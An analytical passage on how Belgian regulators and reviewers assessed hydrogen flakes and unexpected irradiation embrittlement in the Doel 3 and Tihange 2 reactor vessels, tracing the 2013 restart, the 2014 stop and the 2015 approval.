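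FANC and Mistras Group, a company that specialises in acoustic testing, accepted the result. However, its wording differs slightly from the criterion. FANC reported that no sound had reached category III of a French industry guide and that no area needed further investigation, which does not quite mean that the sensors recorded no crack activity. The unchanged ultrasonic results are better evidence that the flakes had not changed. The ultrasonic method underestimated the size of flakes, as Electrabel discovered a year later, but it could still reveal a change between two measurements made in the same way.

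A more serious limit was that the load test did not reproduce the shock of a cold-water injection, the most dangerous case for an embrittled vessel. Bel V would have preferred a test that reproduced the most severe load a vessel can face, but accepted that only a pressure test was feasible. The test, done in spring 2013, also could not show how the steel would behave after further years of neutron exposure.

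### How the 50°C allowance passed

The laboratory tests were supposed to show whether 50°C was enough. Bel V's *Flaw indications in the RPVs of Doel 3 and Tihange 2* (2013) describes how Electrabel went about it. Samples of VB395 taken from between the flakes became brittle at a temperature about 11°C higher than flake-free samples from the same end of the ring. In other samples, the laboratory used a flake itself as the starting crack, and these came out about 14°C worse again. Electrabel added the 17°C it had calculated for the effect of radiation on the impure streaks:

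11°C + 14°C + 17°C = 42°C

Bel V, AIB-Vinçotte and the Belgian professors all accepted that 50°C was therefore sufficient. Some of the figures were cautious. The 11°C was small enough to be measurement error, but Electrabel counted it as real. The 17°C applied only where impurities and neutron exposure were both at their peak. For the most critical flaws, the figure was between 4°C and 12°C, which lowers the total to at most 37°C.

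But the test results had cut Electrabel's reserve from 33°C in December to 8°C by May, or at least 13°C for the most critical flaws. Bel V also reported that flake-free steel from the top of VB395 became brittle at a temperature about 20°C lower than flake-free steel from the bottom. This difference within a single forging was larger than the remaining reserve. The 17°C also still came from a formula for steel without flakes.

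The tests on larger samples could not settle this either. The samples were bars cut from a much thicker forging, 25 millimetres thick for pulling and 30 by 60 millimetres for bending. Electrabel had told Bel V in January that the bending samples would measure about 60 by 60. The bent bars held well beyond the predicted load, and the pulled bars with tilted flakes stretched by more than 5% at room temperature before they broke. Bel V considered room temperature representative of the coldest state in which the irradiated vessels could be under full pressure. To make that comparison, it had to assume how much more brittle the vessels were than the unirradiated samples. It based that assumption on the 50°C allowance, so the pulling tests could not check the allowance independently.

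### Whether FANC should have waited

FANC had reasons not to wait for the irradiated samples. The surveillance capsules from both reactors showed only modest embrittlement, and the French formula that Electrabel used had overestimated it. Denys and colleagues knew of no report that the steel between flakes becomes more brittle. If the allowance proved too small, the calculations of the time indicated that only the four flaws and groups of flaws in Doel 3 would be affected. Tihange 2 had none that would be affected, and the International Expert Review Board stressed that its doubts mattered less there.

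Waiting for the irradiation result, which proved unexpected, would also have kept two of Belgium's seven reactors idle until March 2014, ten months after the approval. Neither of FANC's 2013 reports mentions the cost of delay or the electricity supply, so it is unclear how much either affected the decision. Bel V did write in January 2013 that it had focused its review on certain points partly because of "time constraints".

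But FANC had itself demanded certainty. The capsules contained ordinary steel without flakes. The lack of reports about brittle steel between flakes meant little because, as AIB-Vinçotte had pointed out, nobody had published anything on irradiated flaked steel. Electrabel's calculation added the damage from flakes to the damage from radiation, assuming that neither made the other worse. Only the postponed test could show whether the combined damage was greater.

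FANC could have asked for the 100°C calculation without changing its timetable, because the calculation needed no new samples or irradiation. If the vessels had passed, a bad result from the later irradiation test would have mattered much less. If Doel 3 had failed, FANC would have known before the restart that the reactor's safety depended on a value nobody had measured, and could have treated the two reactors differently, as the board's remarks about Tihange 2 suggested. Postponing the irradiation test was defensible, but it is hard to see why FANC also dropped the calculation that was meant to make the postponement safe.

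### The decision of May 2013

On 17 May 2013 FANC concluded that Electrabel had resolved all the concerns behind the short-term requirements and that both reactors could restart safely. Bel V had found no reason to consider the safety case inconclusive.

By then, the line between short-term and mid-term requirements had become less sharp. AIB-Vinçotte's *Doel 3* (2013), dated the day before the approval, calls Electrabel's answers satisfactory but requires further work on at least four of them, all of which could be done after the restart. Electrabel still had to provide more evidence for the computer simulations behind its detection limits, strength data for ghost lines, and the results of hydrogen measurements that were still running. It also had to visually check some brackets that might hide flakes.

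FANC added one condition that could keep a reactor shut down. After a severe event, such as an actual injection of emergency water while at power, Electrabel would have to inspect the vessel again before the reactor could resume operation. The mid-term requirements had a deadline, but FANC's decision specifies no consequence if the tests still under way gave a bad result before that date. It does not specify how much extra brittleness in the irradiated samples, or how large an error in the flaw sizes, would oblige Electrabel to stop.

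### The stop in March 2014

Electrabel had until the end of the refuelling outages planned for April and May 2014 to complete the mid-term work. Work on two of the five requirements revealed problems before then. In February, tests to qualify the inspection method showed that it had underestimated the size of flakes. In March, irradiated samples of VB395 proved more brittle than expected, which cast doubt on the 50°C allowance.

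Electrabel brought both outages forward and stopped the reactors that month. The English summary of FANC's 2015 report does not say who decided this ("it was decided"), but the Dutch summary says the operator did and describes the step as preventive.

Within a year of the approval, FANC's conditions had produced evidence that undermined the safety case. The irradiation test was done only because a reviewer had asked for it. But by then both reactors had run for about nine months under a safety case that underestimated the flaw sizes and relied on an allowance that was now in doubt. Normal operation could not have exposed either problem, because they matter most when cold water enters a hot vessel. The experts' doubts about the inspection and the allowance, recorded in January 2013, had proved justified.

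It is less clear whether FANC could have ordered the stop. Its 2013 reports show that it could withhold permission to restart, but they do not mention a power to shut down a running reactor. Because Electrabel made the decision itself, FANC never had to try to use such a power. The outages were also only weeks away, and FANC could then have refused a restart. If the same results had arrived in the autumn of 2013, FANC's deadline would still have been about half a year off, and a prompt stop would have depended on Electrabel's judgement or on a power that FANC had not written into its conditions.

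## Predicting how brittle the steel would become

Irradiated samples of VB395, the rejected French forging, led Electrabel to stop both reactors in March 2014. They were far more brittle than the standard formula predicted. Bel V's *Quasi-laminar flaw indications* (2015) puts the excess at about 50°C for a neutron exposure close to that of the vessels after 40 years. As little as 8°C of the old 50°C allowance had been set aside for unexpected effects.

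FANC asked Electrabel to find the cause and to justify a new way of predicting how brittle the vessels would become. Electrabel never found the cause, so the new method had to allow for an unexplained effect.

### Embrittlement without the usual hardening

The tests took place in BR2, a research reactor of the Belgian nuclear research centre SCK CEN. BR2 produces neutrons at such a high rate that about a month inside it equals more than 40 years in the wall of a power reactor. The samples sat in a loop that imitates the conditions in a pressurised water reactor.

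Laboratories measure the damage with the Charpy test, in which a swinging hammer breaks small notched bars at a series of temperatures. They note the temperature at which a bar absorbs 41 joules as it breaks. The rise in this temperature after irradiation serves as the measured shift in RTNDT.

Neutrons normally make steel harder as well as more brittle. In VB395 the hardening was as predicted, but the embrittlement was much greater.

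A further experiment suggested that a second process, besides ordinary radiation hardening, was making the steel brittle. Ordinary radiation hardening disappears after 150 hours at 450°C. This treatment returned VB395 steel to its normal strength but removed only 41°C of its 120°C shift, roughly the part that the standard formula could explain. An hour at 610°C removed about 80% of the shift.

Steel can become brittle without hardening, typically when phosphorus collects at the boundaries between its crystals. The steel then breaks along those boundaries. The broken VB395 samples did not show this pattern.

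### Four campaigns in BR2

Electrabel followed the first campaign with three more. Together with tests on unirradiated steel, the programme came to more than 1,500 tests.

| Campaign | Steel irradiated | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Chivas 9, February 2014 | VB395, flaked zone | Check the 50°C allowance |
| Chivas 10, April–May 2014 | VB395 from several places; unflaked steel from Doel 3 | Repeat the result and find out whether the test conditions had caused it |
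| Chivas 11, July–August 2014 | VB395 at lower fluence | Find out how the effect grows with exposure |
| Chivas 12, February 2015 | KS02, a German forging with flakes | Find out whether another flaked steel reacts in the same way |

Chivas 10 confirmed the extra embrittlement in VB395, while the Doel 3 samples in the same campaign behaved normally. Some of the Doel 3 samples came from the end of the upper core shell. Their shift matched that of the same steel in the reactor's own surveillance capsules, so BR2's intense radiation had not exaggerated the damage. The others came from a disc that the makers had cut out of the ring carrying the nozzles. The disc contained zones of uneven composition like those where flakes form, and these zones behaved like the rest of the disc.

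In Chivas 11, the shifts followed a regular curve as exposure increased. Below about 4 × 10¹⁹ neutrons per square centimetre, Bel V could not distinguish them from the normal variation in French vessel steels. Above that level they were clearly distinct, although Bel V judged this from a graph, without a statistical test.

Electrabel also tested whether the flakes caused the embrittlement. Samples with a flake as the starting crack were practically as tough as samples taken between flakes. At the far end of the ring, where there are no flakes, the steel had a normal shift. But the stress needed to split its crystals fell with exposure, as it did in the flaked zone, so the far end may have had a milder form of the same problem.

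The accounts conflict on the flake-free steel next to the flaked zone. FANC's *International Review Board Final Report* (2015), written by a panel of outside specialists, states that this steel shifted as much as the steel between the flakes. Bel V saw no apparent extra shift there in the Charpy tests. If the panel is right, steel without flakes showed the full effect, which would be good evidence that flakes do not cause the effect.

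### The German forging KS02

KS02 was half of a ring forged for the vessel flange of a large German reactor. The makers rejected it in 1971 because it showed many indications of flaws, and a German research programme later used it to study manufacturing defects. In 2012 Electrabel described the flaws as voids that formed as the steel solidified and were stretched during forging. In 2014, when the company needed a second flaked steel, it searched the archives, examined leftover pieces and concluded that the flaws were hydrogen flakes. The new conclusion suited Electrabel's needs, but it was based on physical examination, and the reviewers accepted it.

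A small block in Stuttgart still contained a few dozen flakes, and Areva had kept irradiated samples from the German programme in Erlangen. The new tests agreed with the old ones. KS02 showed the usual link between hardening and embrittlement, and its shifts lay along the upper edge of the range predicted by the French formula.

That formula does not strictly apply to KS02, which contains 1.29% nickel, compared with 0.65–0.77% in the Belgian vessels. Nickel increases embrittlement, so reviewers expected larger shifts in KS02 than in the Belgian steel. They considered it important that KS02, which is full of flakes, had aged roughly as its composition suggested.

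### The formula of 2015

The SCK CEN paper *Material properties of reactor pressure vessel shells* describes how the campaigns led to a new curve for RTNDT, which replaced the flat 50°C. In words, the formula reads:

RTNDT after irradiation = initial RTNDT + segregation + standard shift + VB395 shift + margin

| Term | What it covers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial RTNDT | The brittleness of the new steel, as RDM measured it on each ring | Different for each ring |
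| Segregation | The uneven composition of the zones where the flakes lie | 10°C |
| Standard shift | Normal radiation damage, from the French code RSE-M | A factor for copper, phosphorus and nickel × fluence^0.59 |
| VB395 shift | The part of the shift in VB395 that the standard formula cannot explain | A second factor × fluence^0.59 |
| Margin | Uncertainty in the first three terms | About 27°C |

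To obtain the margin, Electrabel combined three uncertainties: 8.3°C for the initial value, 5°C for segregation and 9.3°C for the standard shift. The usual rule is to square them, add the squares, take the root and double the result:

2 × √(8.3² + 5² + 9.3²) ≈ 27°C

The doubling should ensure that the true value exceeds the prediction in only about one case in forty.

In both reactors, the upper core shell had the highest predicted RTNDT at the end of its life. Electrabel compared these predictions with the 132°C limit in the American rule on cold water entering a hot, pressurised vessel.

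| | Doel 3 | Tihange 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Segregation and margin | 37°C | 37°C |
| Initial RTNDT and both radiation shifts | 78.2°C | 79.3°C |
| End-of-life RTNDT | 115.2°C | 116.3°C |
| Limit | 132°C | 132°C |
| Room left | 16.8°C | 15.7°C |

Under the American rule, an operator does not have to carry out a special analysis of such a shock if the vessel's reference temperature stays below 132°C. Reaching that limit would not make the vessel break. Electrabel had to calculate separately whether every flake was harmless, because a value below the limit does not prove it.

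### Why the old allowance was stricter at first and laxer later

The old allowance added 50°C at any fluence. The VB395 shift starts at zero and grows by about half each time the fluence doubles. If the shift reached 50°C at 6.5 × 10¹⁹ neutrons per square centimetre, it would be about 17°C at 1 × 10¹⁹, 25°C at 2 × 10¹⁹ and 38°C at 4 × 10¹⁹.

The other terms changed too, so the two predictions do not cross exactly where the VB395 shift reaches 50°C. Bel V puts the crossover at about 4 × 10¹⁹ for Doel 3 and 4.5 × 10¹⁹ for Tihange 2. Above those levels, the new method predicts more brittle steel than the old one. Electrabel expected the inner wall to receive 6.2 × 10¹⁹ at Doel 3 and 6.7 × 10¹⁹ at Tihange 2 over 40 years. If exposure built up evenly, Doel 3 reached the crossover after about 26 years of operation (4 ÷ 6.2 × 40) and Tihange 2 after about 27 (4.5 ÷ 6.7 × 40), both before inspectors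 found the flaws.

Steel deeper in the wall receives fewer neutrons. At a quarter and at three quarters of the wall's thickness, the new formula gave a lower end-of-life RTNDT than Electrabel had used in 2012, partly because the company now counted 38 years of operation instead of 40. Electrabel therefore left its limits on pressure and temperature during heating and cooling unchanged despite the alarming test result, and Bel V agreed.

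### The International Review Board

FANC set up an International Review Board, separate from the International Expert Review Board of 2013, to examine the prediction. Tim Williams, formerly of Rolls-Royce, chaired the board of nine specialists from seven countries. FANC asked the board how tough the steel would be and whether Electrabel was right to exclude hydrogen as the cause of the extra embrittlement. The members had to take the sizes of the flaws and the loads on them as given, and FANC did not ask them whether the reactors were safe.

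The board had some ties to the other parties. Kim Wallin worked at VTT, a Finnish laboratory that tested steel for Electrabel. Randy Nanstad worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in the United States, which FANC later hired for what it called a "fully independent" review. William Server worked at ATI Consulting, which *ORNL Evaluation of Electrabel Safety Cases for Doel 3 / Tihange 2* lists alongside Oak Ridge.

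The board first met in November 2014 and found that the case was not mature enough for a firm judgement. Among other concerns, it worried that BR2's intense radiation might make the results misleading. FANC and Bel V reached a similar view and sent Electrabel a list of requests in December. Electrabel's response included the KS02 campaign.

At the second meeting, in April 2015, eight of the nine members had no major concerns. They had a minor concern about the initial RTNDT, which the makers had measured at one end of each ring, where the composition is more even than around the flakes. In unirradiated KS02, the transition temperature was 47°C higher in uneven zones than elsewhere. The majority thought such a difference much less likely in the thinner Belgian rings. They wrote that even if both this effect and the VB395 shift applied to the vessels, about 30°C would remain before the most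 heavily loaded flaws reached their limit.

The ninth member, whom the report does not name, considered the initial RTNDT a major concern. Doel 3's lower core shell has so many indications near its inner surface that this member thought it might be a special case that tests on unflaked steel from the nozzle ring could not represent. The cloud of flakes there seems to be cut off at the inner surface, so the uneven steel may continue up to the lining. The makers may also have repaired surface flaws there without recording the repairs.

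The dissenter also pointed out that the vessels contain more phosphorus than either test forging. Electrabel's published analyses of the molten steel support this, showing 0.008–0.015% phosphorus in the Belgian rings, compared with 0.006% in VB395 and 0.008% in KS02. Electrabel replied to the dissenter after the April meeting, but the objections remained in the final report of August 2015.

### FANC sends the formula back

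In May 2015 FANC partly shared the ninth member's concern and told Electrabel that the formula was not yet acceptable. Electrabel had admitted that the uneven zones might start out less tough, but argued that caution elsewhere in the calculation made up for this. Bel V rejected this argument because it wanted each term to be cautious enough by itself.

Bel V estimated from steel discs cut from the nozzle rings of both reactors that the difference was between 0°C and 20°C. Unpublished measurements on other steel suggested about 10°C. Electrabel reached the same figure by a different method. In June it added the segregation term to the formula, which FANC accepted.

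The new term added 10°C but barely changed the result, because the margin fell by about 9°C at the same time. Electrabel's first version had included an uncertainty for the VB395 shift, which brought the margin to 36.2°C. Bel V considered that figure statistically meaningless, since all the known examples of this embrittlement came from a single forging. It preferred to treat the value from VB395's flaked zone as an upper limit, with no uncertainty attached.

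Electrabel also assumed less enrichment in copper, nickel and phosphorus around the flakes, which reduced the standard shift. The formula that came out of the review was better reasoned, but it predicted no more embrittlement than the original for any of the core shells, so Electrabel did not repeat the fracture calculations it had made with the first version.

### Was VB395 an outlier?

Electrabel argued that VB395 was an outlier with a problem the vessels did not share. The forging did have an unusual history. The steelmakers had cast it in air as a hollow ingot, whereas the Belgian rings came from solid ingots cast under vacuum and then pierced. Residue from an earlier batch of stainless steel had contaminated the ladle and raised the chromium content. The heat treatment was irregular. *Mechanical properties of a forged ferritic steel vessel shell containing hydrogen flakes*, on tests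 by the French institute IRSN, also mentions an incident during degassing, the step that removes hydrogen.

The board added that VB395 was unusually strong even before irradiation. The board also knew of no other forging in which one part had shifted so much more than another.

But Electrabel had treated VB395 as representative until it produced a bad result. Greens/EFA's *Flawed reactor pressure vessels in the Belgian NPPs* argued that a forging with a different manufacturing history could not represent the vessels at all. In that case, both the alarming result and the reassuring ones, such as the tests of flaked steel before irradiation, would be irrelevant. FANC maintained that VB395 was still representative of flaking and of unirradiated steel, and was unrepresentative only in its response to radiation.

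Bel V thought the vessels were probably unaffected, but found that this claim lacked a "sound and well-reasoned demonstration". In its view, nothing known about VB395 and KS02 before irradiation, including their composition, grain size and heat treatment, would have led anyone to expect trouble in only one of them. Normal results from Doel 3's nozzle ring and upper core shell therefore could not show that the two most heavily flaked rings, Doel 3's lower core shell and Tihange 2's upper core shell, were unaffected. Electrabel had not irradiated any steel from the Doel 3 lower shell, and its samples from the Tihange 2 upper shell came from a zone without flakes.

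KS02 shows only that flakes do not always bring extra embrittlement. Bel V pointed out that flakes might still make a steel susceptible to it, or might form most readily in steel that is already susceptible. To rule out the first possibility, Electrabel needed a steel with the extra embrittlement but no flakes. The far end of VB395 might qualify, but only if the drop in the stress needed to split its crystals counts as the same kind of embrittlement. Electrabel had irradiation data for only two flaked steels, and one of them had behaved abnormally.

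### Applying the bad result to the vessels

FANC accepted that VB395 was probably an outlier but required the formula to treat the vessels as if they shared its problem. Most of the board thought this addition probably unnecessary, and ORNL called it an additional conservatism. Bel V disagreed with that description and regarded the VB395 shift as a reserve for missing knowledge, which Electrabel could not also count as spare margin.

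This was a reasonable way to decide without knowing the cause. The approval no longer depended on the outlier argument, because the formula covers vessels as susceptible as the flaked zone of VB395. The tests also went up to 7.0 × 10¹⁹ neutrons per square centimetre, slightly more than either vessel would receive in 40 years, so there was no need to extrapolate to higher exposure.

The vessels may still be more susceptible than VB395. Bel V took the value from one forging as the upper limit because it had nothing better. The mechanism is unknown, so nobody can say what would make the effect larger. The dissenter's point about phosphorus is relevant because one of the two mechanisms Electrabel suspects involves impurities that collect around carbide particles in the steel. The other is a loss of strength in martensite, a hard form of steel common in VB395's ghost lines.

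Like the 2013 board, the majority of this board was reassured mainly by Electrabel's low figures for the load on the flakes, which the board had not checked. If the loads were that low, an error in the formula would matter for only a few flakes.

It recommended more work on the cause, including electron microscopy and atom probe tomography, which maps individual atoms. Electrabel's methods had been too coarse to show the nanometre-scale changes through which radiation damages steel. A 2016 conference paper, *Root Cause Analysis of the Unexpected Behaviour of a Flaked Material*, again ruled out hydrogen and described two possible mechanisms as "still open to discussion". INRAG's *Material Problems in Reactor Pressure Vessels* (2018), a critical analysis of the safety cases, still reported considerable doubts about the embrittlement curves.

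The 2016 paper concluded that the vessels should not show the effect, because their records mention none of the manufacturing problems suspected in VB395. The lack of any mention is weak evidence about heat treatment, one of the suspected causes, because the surviving files contain little detail about it.

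## The fracture calculation and the 2015 approval

Electrabel's new formula predicted how tough the steel would be. The company still had to calculate the load at the tip of each of the 16,196 flaws reported in 2014 and show that, even during the worst events the reactors were designed for, the load would stay below the predicted toughness.

Electrabel followed the 1992 edition of the American engineering code. FANC had noted in January 2013 that the code's procedure suits damage that develops in service, not large numbers of interacting flaws in the original steel. The code supplied safety factors and a general approach, but Electrabel had to work out for itself how to treat thousands of closely spaced flaws.

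Bel V called the flaking a "major deviation" from the quality required of a reactor vessel, and held that no calculation could restore that quality. Electrabel could show only that the vessels were still fit for service. Bel V therefore wanted it to show that every flaw met the code and that almost all of the flaws carried so little load that they hardly affected the vessel's strength.

### From a flaw to a pass or a fail

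Electrabel first grouped flaws that lay close together. A crack can raise the load on another crack nearby, so engineers usually replace close neighbours with one larger flaw that encloses them. Electrabel set the threshold for grouping at a 6% increase in load. It calculated the zone within which two flaws would affect each other that much, then enlarged it by 20% to allow for other flaws in the same cluster.

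Next it drew a box around each flaw or group of flaws. The calculation replaced the contents of each box with a single circular crack, whose diameter equalled the longest diagonal on any face of the box. This exaggerates the danger, especially for groups. Bel V reports that for one group of nine flaws from Doel 3, a single flaw enclosing the group carried more than twice the load of any of the nine.

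Each crack then faced the event that would stress it most, which depends on its distance from the stainless steel lining.

| Distance from the lining | Event |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 mm | A pipe breaks and cold emergency water enters the vessel |
| 20–30 mm | The reactor cools down normally |
| More than 30 mm | The reactor heats up normally |

For Doel 3, Electrabel assumed emergency water at 40°C, because it had decided to warm the supply by a further 10°C. The calculation for Tihange 2 used water at 7°C.

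A crack is acceptable under the code if:

load at the crack tip < toughness of the steel ÷ safety factor

The safety factor is √2 (about 1.4) for accidents and √10 (about 3.2) for normal heating and cooling. Electrabel used this condition to derive the largest acceptable crack size for each depth, tilt and RTNDT. It accepted any flaw or group of flaws smaller than half that size.

Electrabel analysed the rest in a detailed three-dimensional computer model. It split the groups back into individual flaws, represented each flaw as an ellipse that fitted its own box, and calculated directly how neighbouring flaws affected each other.

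### The results

| | Doel 3 | Tihange 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws and groups above half the acceptable size | 28 (0.25%) | 9 (0.3%) |
| Of these, above the full acceptable size | 5 | 0 |
| Highest ratio to the acceptable size after detailed modelling | 0.32 | Slightly above 0.5 |

FANC reported that more than 99.75% of the flaws and groups in the two reactors had passed the first screening. Electrabel gave that figure for Doel 3 alone, and Bel V's figure for Tihange 2 works out at 99.7%. AIB-Vinçotte wrote that every flaw ended up below half the acceptable size, but Bel V put one flaw in Tihange 2 just above half, which was still well within the code's limit.

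The five groups in Doel 3 that exceeded the full acceptable size would have failed under the rules of 2012, when Bel V required every flaw to stay within the full limit in the first, rough calculation. In 2015 it tolerated higher values at that stage if the detailed model brought them down. It explained that Electrabel could now run three-dimensional models routinely. It also pointed out that the new grouping rules were less cautious than the old ones, so passing the first screening no longer proved as much.

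In return, Bel V set a different test. It wanted the load on most flaws to be below the minimum toughness that even very brittle steel keeps, divided by the safety factor. A flaw that meets this test is harmless whatever the RTNDT.

Only 11 flaws failed the test, nine in Doel 3 and two in Tihange 2, and even at these the stress intensity stayed below the minimum toughness without the safety factor. Electrabel calculated that the reference nil-ductility transition temperature (RTNDT) of the surrounding steel could be at least 80°C higher than predicted before the flaws reached the code's limit. Bel V gives a margin of more than 100°C for the worst case.

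This was the most important result in the safety case. Nobody could explain why VB395 had become so brittle, but the cause made no difference for all except 11 flaws. The new test also made the argument depend more on the size and grouping of the flaws, since those determine the load.

### The strength of the wall as a whole

Thousands of flaws might also weaken the wall even if none of them spread. Electrabel took the slice of wall with the most flaws and calculated the pressure at which it would give way. The code requires that pressure to be at least 1.5 times the design pressure, or 257 bar.

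Doel 3's wall would hold up to 261 bar, a margin of 1.6% over the required pressure. At Tihange 2 the margin was 2.9%. Oak Ridge National Laboratory gives 269 bar for the same calculation without flaws, so the flakes had reduced Doel 3's margin from 12 bar to 4. Bel V's figures imply a smaller reduction, but still more than half.

The reactors run at about 155 bar, so collapse was unlikely. Still, FANC's verdict of "ample margins" fits the individual flaws better than it fits this result. Bel V accepted that the vessels met the code, but said that a low margin without flakes inspires more confidence than an even lower margin with them.

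### What Bel V questioned

Bel V doubted whether rules based on pairs of flaws would work in dense clusters. To test this, Electrabel compared the load for two typical groups from Doel 3 with and without the extra 20% in the grouping distance. The wider distance added one flaw to a group of two and four flaws to a group of five. The highest load rose by 0.01% in one case and 0.34% in the other. Bel V was satisfied, though two groups are a small sample. It restricted its approval of the rules to the flaws in the Doel 3 and Tihange 2 vessels.

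It also asked how the flakes affect heat flow. A flake lies across the path of heat through the wall and may block it, which would increase the temperature difference around the flake when cold water enters. Electrabel had assumed that heat passes through flakes as easily as through sound steel. When it assumed instead that no heat passes through them, the load on two flakes close to the lining rose by about 10%. The tips of the flakes also stayed slightly warmer and therefore tougher, so the effect on the outcome was smaller than the rise in load.

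Pressure and heat pull the faces of a tilted flake apart and slide them past each other at the same time. Electrabel combined these forces into one figure. According to Bel V, that figure fits a crack that spreads straight ahead, but such cracks normally turn. The figure could therefore be too low. Electrabel argued that the difference almost disappears when the steel is under tension in all three directions, as it is inside the wall, and Bel V raised no objection.

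The most troubling evidence came from laboratory tests in 2013, in which Electrabel pulled apart bars of VB395 containing tilted flakes. At the test temperature of 20°C, the unirradiated steel should have torn gradually. Instead, it tore a short distance and then suddenly broke in a brittle way. The bars had withstood more than the predicted load, but Bel V regarded the way they broke as a "major concern" because it might mean that flakes weakened the steel more than anyone had assumed.

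FANC asked for more tests. In 2014 Electrabel pulled two flaked bars at 100°C, and artificially notched bars without flakes at both 20°C and 100°C. None broke in a brittle way. The notched bars came from the far end of the forging, where the steel turns brittle at a temperature 29°C lower, so the comparison at 20°C could not fully isolate the effect of the flakes. Bel V nevertheless concluded that the tests gave no evidence that flaking had changed how the steel broke, and FANC closed the matter in August 2015.

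### Oak Ridge repeats the screening

For the second restart, FANC hired ORNL to look for mistakes in the safety case and to repeat the main calculation with ORNL's own software. FANC had not used this kind of review in 2013.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory used Electrabel's boxes, pressures, temperatures and material data. It replaced each box with two upright elliptical cracks, one facing along the vessel and one facing around it, and counted the flaw as failing if either crack failed. It then calculated how high the RTNDT could rise before the crack no longer met the code.

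For example, the load on one group in Doel 3's lower core shell peaks 14 minutes after a pipe breaks. The group meets the code as long as the RTNDT is below 65°C, but Electrabel predicted 88°C by the end of the reactor's life, so the group failed by 23°C.

| Calculation | Doel 3 | Tihange 2 | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrabel, half the limit of the 1992 code | 28 | 9 | 37 |
| ORNL, full limit of the 1992 code | 16 | 1 | 17 |
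| ORNL, full limit of the 2004 code | 3 | 1 | 4 |

ORNL attributed most of the gap between 37 and 17 failures to Electrabel's decision to pass only flaws below half the acceptable size. The drop from 17 to 4 came from the newer edition of the code, which uses a more favourable measure of toughness for normal heating and cooling. All four remaining failures involved cold emergency water.

FANC compared ORNL's pass rate of 99.97% with Electrabel's 99.75% and treated it as confirmation. But ORNL's figure corresponds to its four failures under the 2004 code, while Electrabel had used the 1992 code. Under the 1992 code, ORNL found 17 failures in Doel 3. Only 13 of these had also failed Electrabel's screening. The other four flaws or groups of flaws had passed it, even though it was stricter.

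ORNL then fully remodelled the flaw that had failed by the widest margin, number 1660 in Tihange 2. This was a single flaw less than a millimetre below the lining. When ORNL modelled it with its real tilt instead of as two upright cracks, the flaw passed, and the result agreed well with Electrabel's. ORNL wrote that it was "not persuaded" that it needed to repeat the exercise for other flaws.

Picking the worst case was sensible, but that case, flaw 1660, is an isolated flaw. Nearly all of Electrabel's 37 failures were groups of flaws, where the outcome depends on how neighbouring flaws affect each other. ORNL's software treats flaws as independent, and ORNL took the groups from Electrabel. Its work therefore confirmed the calculation for given flaws but did not test the grouping.

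It pointed out that the American code now included much of Electrabel's method, in a supplement dated April 2015. This shows that the engineers responsible for the code found the method sound, but it is weaker as a separate check because the supplement had adopted the rules in question.

Sandia National Laboratories, another American institute, used its own method to challenge Electrabel's grouping and also assessed the ultrasonic technique, according to *Organization of the Independent Safety Review Done by Electrabel*, a paper on the company's internal review. Electrabel's internal safety department had commissioned that work and went on to advise in favour of the restart.

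### Two months and a narrow remit

ORNL started work in September 2015 and sent FANC an interim report on 5 November. Its final report is dated 12 November, the same day as FANC's decision report. Because of what it called "stringent time constraints", ORNL did not recalculate fatigue growth of the flaws or the collapse pressure. It read Electrabel's work on both and found it reasonable.

FANC had also excluded the ultrasonic inspection from the review, and the International Review Board had taken the size of the flaws as given. So neither of the two foreign reviews that FANC arranged in 2014 and 2015 covered the measurements on which the low loads depended, even though an error in those measurements had helped undo the first approval. AIB-Vinçotte and Bel V were responsible for examining them.

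FANC asked ORNL to list any mistakes, unjustified points and points with thin justification. ORNL answered "None identified" to all three. Elsewhere in its report, ORNL wrote that nobody had substantiated the assumption that the vessels would become as brittle as VB395, though it considered the assumption very cautious.

FANC's report justifying the restart quotes ORNL as confirming the safety of the vessels with "18,000 detected flaws". ORNL's revised report of December 2015 gives 16,196, which matches Electrabel's count, and lists only minor revisions to wording and format. FANC's error suggests haste, but the calculation does not depend on the total number of flaws.

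### How independent the reviewers were

FANC chose the outside reviewers itself, and some of them had links to Electrabel. FANC answered two of the possible objections in footnotes to its decision report.

ORNL had worked for Electrabel in 2012 and 2013, when it estimated the probability that the vessels would fail. FANC replied that the Belgian authorities do not usually take such estimates into account, and that the 2015 calculations, which tested each flaw against a fixed limit, were very different. The other footnote concerned Kim Wallin, the International Review Board member from VTT. FANC said it had made sure Wallin took no part in VTT's work for Electrabel.

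These answers address the objection that reviewers were checking their own results, but not the broader objection that an organisation may be reluctant to find fault with a former or current client. FANC could have avoided this concern about ORNL by hiring a laboratory that had not contributed to the first safety case, although few have comparable experience with reactor vessels.

The review groups also shared members. Randy Nanstad and William Server sat on the board that assessed the brittleness formula, then helped write the ORNL report that approved it. Thomas Pardoen of the university in Louvain-la-Neuve belonged to both the board and the group of Belgian professors. FANC presented Nanstad and Pardoen as a "bridge" between the groups. Shared members help experts understand each other's work, but they also meant that ORNL's approval of the formula was not a fresh opinion.

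There is little sign that the reviewers simply did what Electrabel wanted. One board member dissented in writing, Bel V rejected the first version of the formula, and FANC held up the safety case until Electrabel had changed it. Sharing the same data weakened the reviews as independent checks more than past payments between the parties did.

### Method first, results second

In September 2014 FANC divided its review into two stages. It would first decide whether Electrabel's method was relevant, and only then examine its results for the two vessels. Bel V, AIB-Vinçotte and the International Review Board took part in the first stage. ORNL and the Belgian professors joined Bel V and AIB-Vinçotte for the second.

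Approving the method first lets reviewers commit to a standard before they know who will pass. FANC accepted the method in July 2015, and Electrabel submitted its safety cases on 17 July. But the reports that ORNL cites for Electrabel's assessment of the flaws in both vessels date from December 2014, so the company knew its results months before FANC approved the method. The two-stage review could not stop Electrabel from proposing a method it already knew would give a passing result.

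Electrabel submitted the final versions on 28 October. Its internal safety department gave a favourable opinion on 4 November, and Bel V did the same a day later.

### The decision of November 2015

FANC concluded on 12 November that Electrabel had adequately demonstrated the strength of both vessels, and announced the decision on 17 November. Both reactors could run until they were 40 years old, in 2022 for Doel 3 and 2023 for Tihange 2.

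The age limit matched the calculations, which covered embrittlement only up to that age. At the time, the limit did not shorten the reactors' planned operation, because Belgium's 2003 nuclear phase-out law already required them to close in those years.

The other condition was a programme of repeat inspections, starting at the end of the next operating cycle. AIB-Vinçotte had asked for the first within 18 months of the restart. Like the 2013 decision, FANC's conclusions do not specify how much flaw growth, or how many new flaws, would oblige Electrabel to stop the reactors. This time, however, the inspections would use a qualified method, and no test on which the safety case depended was still under way.

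ORNL had also suggested more research into why VB395 had become so brittle, but said the answer was not needed for the two reactors. FANC did not make that research a condition of the restart.

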